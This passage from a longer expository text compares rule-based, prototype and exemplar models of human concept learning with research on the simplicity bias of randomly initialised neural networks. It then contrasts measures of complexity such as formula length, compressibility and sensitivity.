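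Results for the nine labelled drawings from Medin and Schaffer's experiment do not distinguish between the families either. Rational Rules accounts for 98% of the variance (R² = 0.98) in people's average judgements of all sixteen drawings. RULEX, the rule-plus-exceptions model, also reaches 0.98, and Medin and Schaffer's own exemplar model reaches 0.96. Rational Rules has one free parameter here, while each of the others has at least four. However, R² does not measure differences that a linear rescaling would remove. For example, Rational Rules gives drawing 0000 a probability of 0.95, while people accepted it 82% of the time.

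A simple points system does almost as well on the same data. An object gets 0.30 points if feature 1 is 0, 0.04 if feature 2 is 0, 0.28 if feature 3 is 0, and 0.13 if feature 4 is 0. The totals account for 97% of the variance in the sixteen averages. This is a prototype model with four fitted weights, which measures weighted closeness to 0000. It also explains why people judged 0101 to be as typical as 0001, although 0001 shares more features with the prototype. The two objects differ only in feature 2, which has a weight of just 0.04. Because a weighted sum fits the averages so closely, they are weak evidence that anyone used a rule.

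Prototype models do worse on another prediction. A model that adds up points and accepts objects above a threshold should have trouble when no set of weights can separate a concept's members from its non-members. Medin and Schwanenflugel tested this in 1981 with pairs of concepts. One concept has the members 0011, 1100 and 0000, and the non-members 1111, 1010 and 0101. No points system can separate them, because 0011 and 1100 together have the same feature values as 1010 and 0101 together. The other concept in the pair is separable, and its individual features are just as informative. People nevertheless made more errors on the separable concept throughout learning.

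Rational Rules also predicts more errors on the separable concept, without being fitted to these data. The inseparable concept has a perfect rule with four feature mentions, "features 1 and 2 are both 0, or features 3 and 4 are both 0", and the separable one has none that short. RULEX makes the same prediction. The exemplar calculation above, with equal attention to every feature, does too, giving error rates of 26% on the separable concept and 13% on the inseparable one. For this calculation, one non-member printed as 1000 is taken to be 1110, because 1000 is also listed as a member and the balance of the design requires 1110. The experiment therefore counts against simple prototype models, but it does not favour rules over stored examples.

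### From short rules to longer ones

If people prefer simple rules until the evidence outweighs that preference, their judgements should change during learning. In 1982, Medin and colleagues designed a concept that can test this, and in 1993 McKinley and Nosofsky repeated the experiment, testing people early and late in learning. Features 1 and 2 each predict membership correctly for six of the eight examples. Neither feature 3 nor feature 4 predicts membership alone, but together they predict it perfectly, because they match in every member and differ in every non-member.

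Under the short rules, the unseen object 1110 belongs to the category because of its first two features, but under the longer rule it doesn't, because its last two features differ. People accepted it 73% of the time after one pass through the examples, but only 36% of the time by the end. Acceptance of 0000, for which the rules give the opposite answers, rose from 46% to 66%. Rational Rules accounts for 69% of the variance early in learning at b = 1, and 95% late in learning at b = 7. For RULEX the figures are 67% and 99%. The early fit is mediocre for both models, but a simplicity prior correctly predicts the direction of the change, and this prediction covers generalisation to new objects as well as speed of learning.

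Each person's full set of answers can show whether people held different rules or were all equally unsure, which group averages cannot show. A person who uses "feature 1 is 0" on the nine-drawing problem will accept 0110, 0111 and 0000 among the seven unseen drawings and reject the other four. Nosofsky and colleagues reported in 1994 how many people gave each of 36 such patterns of answers. A model that matches every average exactly but treats the seven answers as independent accounts for only 24% of the variance in these frequencies. Rational Rules accounts for 85% if each person holds one rule drawn from the posterior and answers against it 9% of the time. RULEX, which has several more free parameters, accounts for 86%.

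Both models underestimate how many people accepted 0110, 0000 and 1100 and rejected the rest. A majority of the whole group accepted each of these three drawings and no others. A person could produce this pattern by averaging over many rules and always choosing the likelier answer, or by comparing drawings with remembered examples. There is good evidence that most people held a single rule, but some may have been doing something else.

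### Seven features and few examples

In the published experiments, participants had seen at least half of the possible objects before the test. Goodman and colleagues therefore ran a new experiment in which participants' prior preferences could influence their answers more. Forty-seven students studied drawings of amoebas that varied in seven two-valued features, such as a solid or fuzzy boundary and one nucleus or two. For each concept, they saw three to six members and two non-members, chosen at random, for 15 to 30 seconds. They then classified all 128 possible amoebas without feedback. Most students learned several concepts, which gave 140 sets of answers.

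With b fixed at 1 and random errors at 10%, the model gave the answers in a typical set a probability equivalent to about 66% per answer, against 50% for guessing. It beat guessing in 85% of the sets. When Goodman and colleagues fitted both parameters to each set separately, the per-answer probability rose to about 71%. The model's predicted probabilities were also well calibrated. When they grouped answers by the predicted probability of "yes", the prediction accounted for 97% of the variance in how often people said "yes".

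The rule that best explained each set of answers usually involved only one or two of the seven features. In one case, "feature 5 is 0" matched 97% of a student's 128 answers, even though it misclassified one of the five training examples and "feature 1 is 1" fitted all five. A learner who always chose the most probable rule would have used feature 1, but one who drew a rule at random from the posterior would sometimes use feature 5.

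Goodman and colleagues compared the model only with guessing in this experiment. They did not fit RULEX or an exemplar model to the same answers, so the results show that a grammar prior can describe generalisation from sparse examples, but not that it does so better than rival models.

### Using mistakes to compare description languages

All these results depend on the primitives in the grammar. For example, the rule for "red or square but not both" has four feature terms when written with "and", "or" and "not", but only two if the language has a primitive for "exactly one of". The rule for "red or square" also has two, so with that primitive the model predicts that people will learn the two concepts about equally easily.

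Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2016), in *The Logical Primitives of Thought*, used such differences to infer which primitives people have. They taught 108 concepts to 1,596 people online. Each participant had to work out what "wudsy" meant in an alien language from sets of one to five objects. The objects varied in shape, colour and size, with three values each. Participants judged whether each object in a set was wudsy, then saw the correct answers, which stayed on the screen as they went on to the next set. They saw 25 sets and made about 75 judgements each. Each concept had two lists, or fixed sequences of sets, and about 20 people completed each list.

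Of the 108 concepts, 34 need only features and Boolean operators, like "circle and not blue". The remaining 74 depend on the other objects in the set, like "the unique largest object". The Boolean concepts were generally easier, with 25 in the easiest third and none in the hardest. People learned "circle and blue" faster than "circle or blue", and "blue or green" faster than "circle or blue". Many people went abruptly from frequent mistakes to almost none. People learning the same concept also tended to make the same mistakes on the same objects, which suggests they had inferred the same wrong rule from the same examples.

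Those shared mistakes make it possible to compare languages, because a language determines which short rules fit the examples so far, and therefore which mistakes a learner should make on the next set. Piantadosi and colleagues combined each candidate language with a Bayesian learner similar to Rational Rules, but with fitted production probabilities and a memory that favours recent examples. They fitted each version to one list per concept and tested it on the other. The table gives results on that second list for the Boolean concepts. The score is the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to people's answers, relative to the best language.

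| Language or model | Score relative to best | R², individual responses | R², average difficulty of concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| "And", "or", "not", "implies", "if and only if" | 0 | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| The same without "implies" | −8 | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| "And" over "or" (conjunctive normal form) | −36 | 0.89 | 0.69 |
| "Or" over "and" (the Rational Rules form) | −47 | 0.89 | 0.66 |
| "And", "or", "not" | −130 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
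| Only "not both" | −519 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| Best language, flat prior over rules | −2,825 | 0.77 | 0.06 |
| Exemplar model | −7,338 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| Single features, no operators | −15,374 | 0.54 | 0.14 |

A language whose only operator is "not both" can express every Boolean concept, but it makes "or" long, since "A or B" becomes "not both (not both A and A) and (not both B and B)". Its low score shows that two languages can express the same concepts and still predict different human mistakes. The ranking at the top of the table is less certain, because a statistical test found no reliable difference among the first five languages, and the order of the first four changed when the researchers repeated their computations. The first language has the best overall score, but the plain "and", "or", "not" language predicts the average difficulty of concepts better.

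Almost all of the ability to predict which concepts are hard depends on the simplicity prior. In the flat-prior row, where short rules get no preference, the best language accounts for only 6% of the variance in difficulty. It still accounts for 77% of the variance in individual responses, because the examples rule out so many hypotheses. Much of the ability to predict people's responses therefore comes from the rules a learner can express and the examples seen so far.

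The fitted parameters also suggest that the grammar's preferences are stronger than people's. The models' "temperature", which flattens their preferences when it is above 1, was generally above 1, and Piantadosi and colleagues take this as a sign that the priors were overconfident. The models also treated about half of the labels as random noise, and gave an example ten places back only a tenth of the weight of the latest one. The models that fit well therefore describe a forgetful learner with a weakened prior rather than an ideal Bayesian learner.

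The exemplar model did badly, but it was simple. It generalised by comparing whole sets of objects with earlier sets, and it had five free parameters, while the best language had 27. The comparison did not include ALCOVE or RULEX. The results are hard to explain by similarity to earlier sets alone, but they do not settle the older dispute over single objects.

### Rules about other objects

The remaining 74 concepts need quantifiers, such as "some" and "all". First-order quantifiers range over the objects in a set. For example, "the unique largest object" means "every other object is smaller than this one". Second-order quantifiers range over properties, as in "there is some colour that all the objects have". Piantadosi and colleagues started from the richest Boolean language and added every combination of four groups of primitives, which gave 16 languages. The groups were the ordinary first-order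 quantifiers, "at most one", exact small numbers ("exactly one", "exactly two" and "exactly three"), and a limited form of second-order quantification over colours, shapes and sizes.

The best language had the ordinary first-order quantifiers and "at most one". On all 108 concepts it scored about 2,800 points better than the same Boolean language without quantifiers. Adding the second-order primitives lowered the score in all eight comparisons. Charles Kemp's 2012 study, which used the shortest description in predicate logic to predict difficulty in 11 domains, also found that people quantify over objects more readily than over features. Both findings concern what comes naturally when people learn from examples; people can still understand a sentence about a colour that several objects share.

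Even the best language accounted for only 66% of the variance in individual responses, compared with about 88% for the Boolean concepts alone. Piantadosi and colleagues suggest that their quantifiers may differ from the ones people use, or that people may respond more variably to such complex concepts. The learning curves give some support to both explanations. On concepts involving uniqueness and small numbers, the models predicted mistakes late in learning that people did not make, which suggests that some primitives were missing or badly chosen.

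But people also failed to learn many of the target concepts. For "blue, and another object has the same shape", a participant could do quite well by using the rule "blue" throughout. A language without quantifiers cannot express most of the 74 concepts, yet it accounted for 58% of the variance on the full set because it could express the simpler rules that people adopted instead. On the full set, concept difficulty was easier to predict than individual responses. The best language accounted for 78% of the variance in average accuracy across concepts, more than any language did for the Boolean concepts alone. One likely reason is that the full set has more systematic variation to predict, since it contains both very easy and nearly impossible concepts.

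### Where the primitives come from

Inferring primitives from people's mistakes partly answers the objection that modellers choose a convenient language. But the method only compares languages that someone thought to include, and Piantadosi and colleagues selected the concepts by hand and assumed the features of shape, colour and size. Independent experiments can help justify the choice of features. Kruschke (1993) found that people learned a boundary along one dimension much more easily than the same boundary rotated by 45 degrees, which supports treating the original dimensions, rather than their sum and difference, as primitive.

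A deeper problem is how a learner could acquire a new primitive. *The End of Radical Concept Nativism* (Rule and Piantadosi, 2025) sets out the philosopher Jerry Fodor's argument that no one can. If learning means forming and testing hypotheses, a learner must be able to state a hypothesis that expresses a concept before learning that concept. If the learner can state it using existing concepts, the concept is not a new primitive, and if not, the learner has no hypothesis to test. Bayesian learning has this structure, since evidence moves probability among hypotheses that the language could already express. Fodor eventually concluded that all primitive concepts are innate, along with nearly every concept that a single word can name, including "carburettor".

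Rule and Piantadosi dispute three of the argument's assumptions. They think it unlikely that people can gain any theoretical expressive power, because a small set of operations can already be enough to express anything computable. In practice, though, people lack the memory and time to reach most of those possibilities, and building new combinations can change what they are able to think. Rule and Piantadosi also argue that most concepts have internal structure, so a word like "carburettor" need not name a primitive. Finally, they argue that having a concept is a matter of degree, which they propose to measure with information theory.

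In library learning, programs store useful combinations under a name and then use the name as if it were a primitive. The language still cannot express anything new, but some of its descriptions become much shorter, as the long rule D2 did when its concept became a fifth feature of the drawings. Because a simplicity prior depends on description length, a learner can acquire a new primitive in the sense that affects the prior, even if Fodor is right that it adds no expressive power.

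There is some evidence that people use newly learned concepts as building blocks for later ones, and Goodman and colleagues cite experiments by Schyns and Rodet (1997) as showing this. Models of child development also build new concepts from simpler parts. In *Learning and the language of thought*, Piantadosi (2011) applied a grammar-based learner to number words and quantifiers, and found that it could explain several stages and errors in how children acquire them. It is much less clear which concepts people start with. *Towards a universal language of concepts* (Parab, 2026), a survey completed in 2022, treats the division between primitive and learned concepts as an open question.

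If the language grows, people with different histories should find different rules simple, and each person's prior should change from one task to the next. The models in this section do not allow for either. Piantadosi and colleagues fitted one language to everyone, although half of their participants learned two or more concepts and one learned 80. Someone who has just spent 25 sets working out "the unique largest object" may find "the unique largest blue object" easier to learn than someone who has not, but a fixed grammar gives both the same prior.

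## The prior over functions in a randomly initialised network

An untrained neural network has its own counterpart to the grammar prior, and nobody has to design it. Set all the weights at random, present each of the sixteen drawings in turn, and write down the sixteen yes-or-no answers. They define one of the 65,536 possible concepts. Fresh random weights often give a different concept, but some concepts come up far more often than others. The probability that random weights produce the function f is the network prior, P(f). If θ stands for a complete set of weights and p(θ) for the distribution they come from, then

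P(f) = ∫ 1[the network with weights θ computes f] p(θ) dθ,

where the bracket counts as 1 if the statement inside it is true and as 0 otherwise.

Researchers estimate P(f) by drawing weights many times and counting how often f appears. This works only for common functions. If f never appears in 10⁸ draws, its probability is probably below about 10⁻⁸, but the count can't be used to estimate how far below.

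The network prior P(f) is defined directly over concepts, so there is no need to add up the probabilities of differently worded formulas for the same concept. The counterpart of those formulas is the set of weight settings that compute the same function f. P(f) is large when that set has a large share of the probability at initialisation.

### One unit, worked by hand

The smallest network is a perceptron, a single unit that outputs "yes" when the weighted sum of its inputs is above zero. A perceptron with two features has two weights, w₁ and w₂, whose signs can combine in four ways. The table shows the function it computes for each combination when w₁ is larger in absolute value than w₂.

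| Sign of w₁ | Sign of w₂ | Members | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| − | − | none | "false" |
| − | + | 01 | Feature 1 is 0 and feature 2 is 1 |
| + | − | 10, 11 | Feature 1 is 1 |
| + | + | 01, 10, 11 | Feature 1 is 1 or feature 2 is 1 |

If w₂ is larger, the two features swap roles in the middle rows. When positive and negative weights are equally likely, each row has probability 1/4, so the concept is equally likely to have zero, one, two or three members. The only concept here with no members therefore has probability 1/4, and the two concepts with one member have a combined probability of 1/4.

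*Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (Mingard, Skalse and colleagues, 2019) proves that the same pattern holds for any number of features n. Every concept size from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1 has probability 2⁻ⁿ, because each of the 2ⁿ sign combinations gives a concept of a different size. With seven features, the concept with no members has probability 1/128. If all 2¹²⁸ functions of seven features were equally likely, its probability would be 2⁻¹²⁸.

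The "entropy" in the title measures how evenly a function divides the inputs. It is 0 when all inputs get the same answer and 1 when half get each. A low-entropy concept has a fairly short formula, since one can list its few members or its few non-members. But a concept with a short formula need not have low entropy. "Feature 1 is 1" has the highest possible entropy and one of the shortest rules. Mingard and colleagues found a second bias that partly covers such cases, in that simpler concepts often came up more frequently than others of the same size. Unlike the result about size, this second bias depends on the distribution of the weights. They also proved that in infinitely wide networks the bias towards low entropy grows with each added layer of ReLU units, which pass on their weighted sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise.

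### Sampling a larger network

A perceptron cannot compute "features 1 and 2 match", so it is too limited to compare with a grammar that can express every concept. A year earlier, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, had sampled a network with seven binary inputs and two layers of 40 ReLU units, which can compute almost all of the 2¹²⁸ functions. They drew up to 10¹⁰ sets of weights and ranked the functions by how often they appeared. The function at rank r had a probability close to

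1 / (r × ln 2¹²⁸), or about 1 / (89r).

Under this formula, the most common function accounts for about 1.1% of all draws and the thousandth most common for about 0.001%. The formula has no adjustable parameters, and changing the distribution of the weights hardly altered the curve. If the formula holds for all 2¹²⁸ ranks, the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude, but this is an extrapolation because 10¹⁰ draws can reveal only the top ten or so of those orders.

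A prior of this form gives each doubling of the rank the same total probability. The functions ranked 1,000 to 2,000 together have about 1/128 of the total, and so do those ranked one million to two million.

The common functions were also simple. Valle Pérez and colleagues described the relation with an upper bound,

P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK̃(f) + b),

where K̃(f) is a computable stand-in for the Kolmogorov complexity of f, and a and b depend on the network but not on f. Each unit of complexity lowers the ceiling on a function's probability by a constant factor, just as each additional bit of length halves the probability of a rule under the prior 2^(−L).

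### Where the bound comes from

The bound has its origin in the coding theorem, which Leonid Levin proved in 1974. Suppose a general-purpose computer runs a program made of random bits. A particular program of L bits comes up with probability 2^(−L), so an output x with a shortest program of K(x) bits appears with probability at least 2^(−K(x)). Longer programs can produce x too, but Levin showed that all of them together raise the probability by at most a constant factor:

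2^(−K(x)) ≤ P(x) ≤ 2^(−K(x) + c).

Kamaludin Dingle, Camargo and Louis derived a weaker result in 2018 for systems that turn random inputs into outputs but are not general-purpose computers running random programs. A network with random weights is one such system. A description of the system is enough to calculate the probability P(x) of each output x, and so to build a code in which x takes about −log₂ P(x) bits. The description and the codeword together specify x, so K(x) cannot exceed their combined length. This puts an upper limit on P(x) that halves with each additional bit of K(x).

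By this argument, a probable function must have a short description, but a function with a short description need not be probable. The argument also does not show that any bias exists, because a network that gave every function the same probability would satisfy the bound too. This is why the 2019 proof for perceptrons was useful, despite its limits. The derivation also requires the description of the system to be short compared with K(x). Describing a network takes far more than the 16 bits needed to list which drawings belong to a concept, so the derivation guarantees nothing for concepts this small. Mingard and colleagues note that the bound nevertheless works well in small systems with computable stand-ins for K, and that nobody fully understands why.

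### Measuring complexity by compression

The usual stand-in is a compression method that Abraham Lempel and Jacob Ziv published in 1976. The function's outputs, listed in numerical order of the inputs (0000, 0001, 0010 and so on), form a string of 0s and 1s. The method reads the string from left to right and cuts it into words, ending each word as soon as it is a sequence that has not occurred before. A repetitive string has few words. K̃ is the average of the word counts for the string and its reverse, multiplied by log₂ of the string's length. For the two constant functions, K̃ is log₂ of the length.

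For the drawings, the string has 16 digits and log₂ 16 is 4. Applied to three rules from the running example, the method gives:

| Rule | String, cut into words | Words | K̃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 is 0 (D1) | 1 · 11111110 · 0000000 | 3 | 12 |
| Feature 2 is 0 | 1 · 1110 · 0001 · 1110000 | 4 | 16 |
| Features 1 and 3 are 0, or features 2 and 4 are 0 (D2) | 1 · 110 · 1100 · 1010 · 0000 | 5 | 20 |

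D2 is more complex than D1, as it should be. But the rules in the first two rows differ only in the name of the feature, and their complexities still differ by 4 because of the order of the inputs in the string. A network whose weights all come from the same distribution is symmetric in its inputs, so the two rules have the same prior.

Larger errors are possible. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, give an example with five features. The string 0011 repeated eight times is the rule "feature 4 is 1", and the string 1001 repeated eight times is the rule "features 4 and 5 match". Each string parses into four words in either direction, so both have a K̃ of 20. But the second rule did not appear once in 10⁸ draws of the weights, and networks trained on 16 labelled inputs did not generalise well on it. This rule is the type II concept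 of Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins with two more irrelevant features. Formula length does separate the two rules, since the second takes four feature mentions and the first takes one. The bound allows such cases because it sets only an upper limit on the probability of a function. Mingard and colleagues argue that these functions account for little of the total probability, because only unusually simple settings of the weights can produce them, and such settings are rare.

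### Varying the strength of the bias

By 2018 researchers knew that random networks favour simple functions and that trained networks generalise well, but they did not know whether the bias towards simple functions explained the generalisation. Testing this requires changing the strength of the bias and seeing whether generalisation changes with it. That is difficult with ReLU units because changing the distribution of the weights barely affects the prior.

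Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, instead used tanh units, which squeeze their weighted sum into the range from −1 to 1 along an S-shaped curve. Their network had seven binary inputs and ten layers of 40 units. For each σ_w from 1 to 8, they drew 10⁸ sets of weights from a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation σ_w. At σ_w = 1 the prior was close to that of a ReLU network, and it became less biased towards simple functions as σ_w increased.

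The bias weakens because large weights amplify small differences. Two inputs that differ in one feature produce slightly different signals in the first layer, and each further layer magnifies the difference until the two outputs are almost unrelated. Physicists call this behaviour chaotic. The 2023 version of the paper shows that in the limit of infinite width, depth and σ_w, the network's answers are independent of each other, and each is equally likely to be yes or no. The prior is then flat, and the network is in the same position as the learner whose 128 surviving concepts split 64 to 64 on every question.

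Mingard and colleagues then trained the networks on target functions of varying complexity. They showed the network 64 of the 128 inputs with their labels, stopped when it classified all 64 correctly, and measured its error on the other 64. They repeated this from 1,000 random starts for each target. For comparison, they included an unbiased learner that picks at random from the 2⁶⁴ functions that fit the labels.

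The unbiased learner did no better than chance on any target. The σ_w = 1 network had low error on simple targets, and its error rose with target complexity. The σ_w = 8 network did significantly worse on simple targets, but the gap closed as the targets became more complex, until both networks did poorly. The function that the σ_w = 1 network learned most often was typically simpler than the target, while the σ_w = 8 network typically learned functions more complex than the target.

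A strong bias towards simplicity makes a network worse at learning some functions, as the no-free-lunch theorems require. The 2023 version includes a network with four binary inputs, the same as the number of features in the drawings. At σ_w = 1, some of the 65,536 possible functions had a prior probability far below 1/65,536, and the network would do worse than random guessing on targets like these.

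### Why a preference for simplicity is not enough

The σ_w = 8 network is still strongly biased towards simple functions. Mingard and colleagues estimate that it gives the simplest ones about 10²⁵ times the average probability. But it still overfits, fitting the training labels with a needlessly complex function and predicting the remaining labels poorly.

The reason is the number of complex functions. There are about 2^K functions with a complexity of K bits, because that is how many descriptions of that length exist. Suppose each of them has a prior proportional to 2^(−αK), where α is the strength of the bias. The probability that a random network computes *some* function of complexity K is then

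P(K) ∝ 2^K × 2^(−αK) = 2^((1−α)K).

If α = 1, the two factors cancel and every level of complexity is equally likely. If α = 0.9, each of the simplest functions is still 2¹¹⁵ times as probable as each function with a complexity of 128 bits, but together, the 128-bit functions are about 7,000 times as probable as all the simplest functions combined.

The same reasoning applies to the estimate for σ_w = 8. A factor of 10²⁵, or about 2⁸³, is a large advantage for a single function, but it is small compared with the number of competing functions, roughly 2¹²⁸. Mingard and colleagues found that P(K) was nearly flat at σ_w = 1, whereas at σ_w = 8 nearly all the probability went to complex functions.

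Training labels help, but they may not make up for a weak simplicity bias. A function unrelated to the target fits 64 labels by chance with probability 2⁻⁶⁴. With α = 1, the unrelated functions that fit have a combined weight of about 2⁻⁵⁷, far less than the 2⁻²⁰ of a target with a complexity of 20 bits. With α = 1/2, the unrelated 128-bit functions that fit alone have a combined weight of 2¹²⁸ × 2⁻⁶⁴ × 2⁻⁶⁴ = 1, about 1,000 times the target's 2⁻¹⁰. This rough count leaves out functions that differ from the target on only a few unseen inputs, so it understates the errors of a learner with α between 1/2 and 1.

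In a further experiment with 100 training labels, Mingard and colleagues discarded every learned function above a complexity limit and gradually raised that limit. All the learners did best when the limit equalled the complexity of the target. Above that point, the unbiased learner's error grew steadily. The error of the σ_w = 1 network hardly changed, because it almost never learned the complex functions that the higher limit allowed. In 10,000 training runs on a target with a K̃ of around 70 or less, it learned no function with a K̃ much above 70, and the σ_w = 8 network learned none much below 70.

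The network prior can therefore count as a strong or a weak preference for simplicity, depending on whether one compares the probabilities of individual functions or the total probability of all functions at each level of complexity. The same distinction applies to the grammar prior, because the number of possible rules grows exponentially with their length.

### Predicting the complexity of what a network learns

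Bayes' rule makes a more exact test possible. With correct labels, the posterior is again the rescaled prior: P(f) divided by P(S), the total prior of all functions that fit the training set S. Averaged over training sets of m examples, this becomes approximately

P(f | S) ≈ P(f) × (1 − ε(f))^m / P(S),

where ε(f) is the proportion of all inputs that f gets wrong. The middle factor is the chance that none of f's errors is among the training examples. For a function with five errors among the 128 inputs and m = 64, it is 0.08. The exact figure is 0.03, since no input can appear twice in the training set. The approximation is therefore crude, but the probabilities in question vary by many orders of magnitude.

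Nobody can compute this for all 2¹²⁸ functions, so Mingard and colleagues grouped them by complexity. For each level K, they multiplied P(K), from the random networks, by the average of (1 − ε)^m for the five functions at that level closest to the target. P(K) depends only on the network, and the average depends only on the data. Mingard and colleagues compared the result with the complexities of the functions that 1,000 trained networks learned.

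The prediction captured the main pattern for both σ_w = 1 and σ_w = 8, across targets of different complexity and training sets of different sizes. Using one or fifty functions per complexity level, instead of five, made little difference. This is good evidence that the prior before training largely determines how complex the learned function is. But calculating the prediction requires knowing the target, and it gives a level of complexity rather than a particular function, while two functions of equal complexity can give different outputs on most unseen inputs.

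Results on images support the same conclusion, though less directly. Mingard and colleagues trained networks on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). Increasing σ_w or adding layers made generalisation worse on both. For MNIST, they also showed that a larger σ_w shifted the prior towards complex functions. Here they used a different measure of complexity, the proportion of images for which a small change alters the network's answer. When they randomised the labels of 25% or 50% of the training images, which makes the target more complex, the advantage of the σ_w = 1 network shrank, as it had with the Boolean functions. The image networks were too large for the full calculation with prior and likelihood.

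### Random sampling and gradient descent

Bayes' rule describes a learner who draws random weights over and over and keeps the first set that fits the data. Real networks start from one random set and follow the gradient, usually by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which bases each step on a small random batch of examples. In 2018, Valle Pérez and colleagues had to assume that SGD samples almost evenly from the weight settings that make no training errors. There is no obvious reason why it should, since it could systematically reach some of these settings and miss others.

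In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) tested the assumption by estimating both the probability that SGD arrives at a function f after training on S and the Bayesian posterior probability of f given S. In their main experiment, a network with two layers of 1,024 units learned to tell even from odd digits using 10,000 MNIST images. They identified each learned function by how it classified 100 test images, which leaves 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible functions that fit the training set.

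For SGD, Mingard and colleagues trained a million networks from different random weights and counted how often each pattern of 100 answers occurred. They needed another method for the posterior, since random weights would practically never classify 10,000 images correctly. As the layers of a random network become infinitely wide, its outputs for any set of images approach a joint bell-curve distribution, known as a Gaussian process. They used a standard formula to adjust this distribution to the training labels, then drew a million patterns of answers for the test images from it.

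The two sets of frequencies agreed closely. For the common functions, they typically differed by less than a factor of ten, although the average probability of a function was 10⁻³⁰. The same few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability under both methods. The 913 functions that both methods found had 99.96% of the probability under the Gaussian process and 97.7% under SGD. Average error on the test images was 1.61% for the Gaussian process and 1.88% for SGD.

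Similar correlations appeared with other variants of gradient descent, with networks designed for images and for text, and on film reviews, radar data and pictures of clothing. The match was less close with cross-entropy, the usual measure of training error for classification. Mingard and colleagues suggest that this may be because they needed an additional approximation to compute the posterior in that case.

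The 2025 study found that SGD and a Gaussian process also gave similar distributions of complexity on the seven-input Boolean problem. This comparison is more demanding than the digit experiment in one respect, because half of the inputs were unseen and the networks made many more errors. But it compares only the functions' complexity, whereas the digit experiment compares individual functions.

### How far the agreement goes

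The digit experiment was easier than the 10³⁰ possible functions make it sound. Both methods misclassified fewer than two of the 100 test images on average, so the common functions differed from the correct one on only a few images. Mingard and colleagues also found that errors on different images were roughly independent, so the probability of a pattern of answers is roughly the product of 100 probabilities, one for each image. The methods' agreement on hundreds of functions is therefore largely agreement on which images are hard. It does not show that they would choose the same rule if two quite different rules fitted the training labels.

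The posterior that matched SGD best also differs from the one in the theory. In the theory, a function either fits the labels or is ruled out. The matching calculation treated the labels as the numbers −1 and 1 and required the network's raw outputs to be close to them, which is stricter than requiring the right sign. And the Gaussian process describes an infinitely wide network. Mingard and colleagues mention a study by Florian Wenzel and others that approximated the posterior of networks of ordinary width and found that its performance differed more from SGD's.

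Changing the batch size also measurably altered the probabilities of individual functions, although adjusting the step size could compensate. The neural tangent kernel is a mathematical description of gradient descent in an infinitely wide network with infinitely small steps. In ten million draws, it produced functions that accounted for only 65.8% of SGD's probability, compared with 97.7% for the Gaussian process. This is more surprising, because one would expect the kernel to resemble SGD more closely than random sampling does. Mingard and colleagues had no firm explanation, but suggested that the infinitely small steps might be responsible.

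The 2025 study deals with such effects by separating the question of why networks with far more weights than examples generalise at all from the question of how to improve a network that already generalises. It explains the first by the prior and attributes further improvement largely to architecture and training. This separation is reasonable for explaining why error is 2% and not 50%. It is less helpful for predicting which of two simple rules a network adopts, since both may be among the tiny fraction of functions that the prior favours, and a modest effect of training could then determine the outcome.

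Feature learning is the hardest effect to dismiss. During training, the inner layers of an ordinary network change what they respond to, which gives later layers more useful signals. This does not happen in the infinitely wide networks that the Gaussian process describes. The close agreement on digits and Boolean functions shows that feature learning contributes little there, but those tasks are small. Mingard and colleagues expect feature learning to be an important reason why deep networks outperform other methods on large datasets. They also think that much of the recent progress in large models such as GPT-4 probably comes from biases that the training procedure adds to the simplicity bias of the random starting weights.

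## Simple by which measure: operators, parity and sensitivity

Random networks favour functions that compress well, and the grammar prior favours functions with short formulas. These preferences are different, because a function can be simple by one measure and complex by another. Parity is the standard example. An object belongs to the parity concept if an odd number of its features have the value 1, so changing any one feature of any object changes whether it belongs.

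### What the invariance theorem guarantees

The invariance theorem limits how far Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language. Write K_A(x) and K_B(x) for the complexity of x in languages A and B. If both languages are general-purpose, the theorem guarantees that

|K_A(x) − K_B(x)| ≤ c

for every x, where c depends on the two languages but not on x.

The proof uses an interpreter for B written in A, which is a program that reads and runs B programs. Such an interpreter exists because A is general-purpose. The interpreter followed by the shortest B program for x is an A program for x, so K_A(x) exceeds K_B(x) by at most the length of the interpreter. The same argument works with the languages swapped, and c is the length of the longer interpreter.

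Changing the language can therefore lengthen one object's shortest program by c and shorten another's by c, so the theorem guarantees the order of two objects only if their complexities differ by more than 2c. Eight bits are enough to list the members of any of the 256 concepts over three two-valued features, and even a compact interpreter is far longer. The theorem therefore does not rule out two languages ranking these concepts in completely different orders.

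The theorem doesn't apply to logical formulas with a fixed set of operators, because nobody can write an interpreter as a formula. A programmer whose language lacks "exclusive or" (exactly one of two conditions holds) can define it once and reuse it, but someone writing a formula has to write it out in full every time. With "exclusive or" as an operator, a formula for the parity of n features needs n feature mentions. With only "and", "or" and "not", it needs at least n², as V. M. Khrapchenko proved in 1971, and in the "or of ands" form that Rational Rules uses, it needs n × 2ⁿ⁻¹. The gap grows with n, so no constant can bound it. For ten features, the three figures are 10, at least 100, and 5,120.

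### Five concepts and three measures

Sensitivity is a measure of simplicity that needs no description language. A concept's sensitivity at an object is the number of single-feature changes that would move the object into or out of the concept, and its average sensitivity is the mean over all objects. For example, the members of the majority concept have the value 1 on at least two of three features. Changing either of the first two features of 110 removes it from the concept, but changing the third does not, so the sensitivity there is 2. Five other objects also have sensitivity 2, while 000 and 111 have sensitivity 0, so the average is 12/8 = 1.5.

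| Concept (three features) | Mentions, "or of ands" | Mentions with "exclusive or" added | Average sensitivity | Objects with sensitivity 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 is 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Features 1 and 2 are both 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Exactly one of features 1 and 2 is 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| At least two features are 1 (majority) | 6 | at most 5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| An odd number of features are 1 (parity) | 12 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

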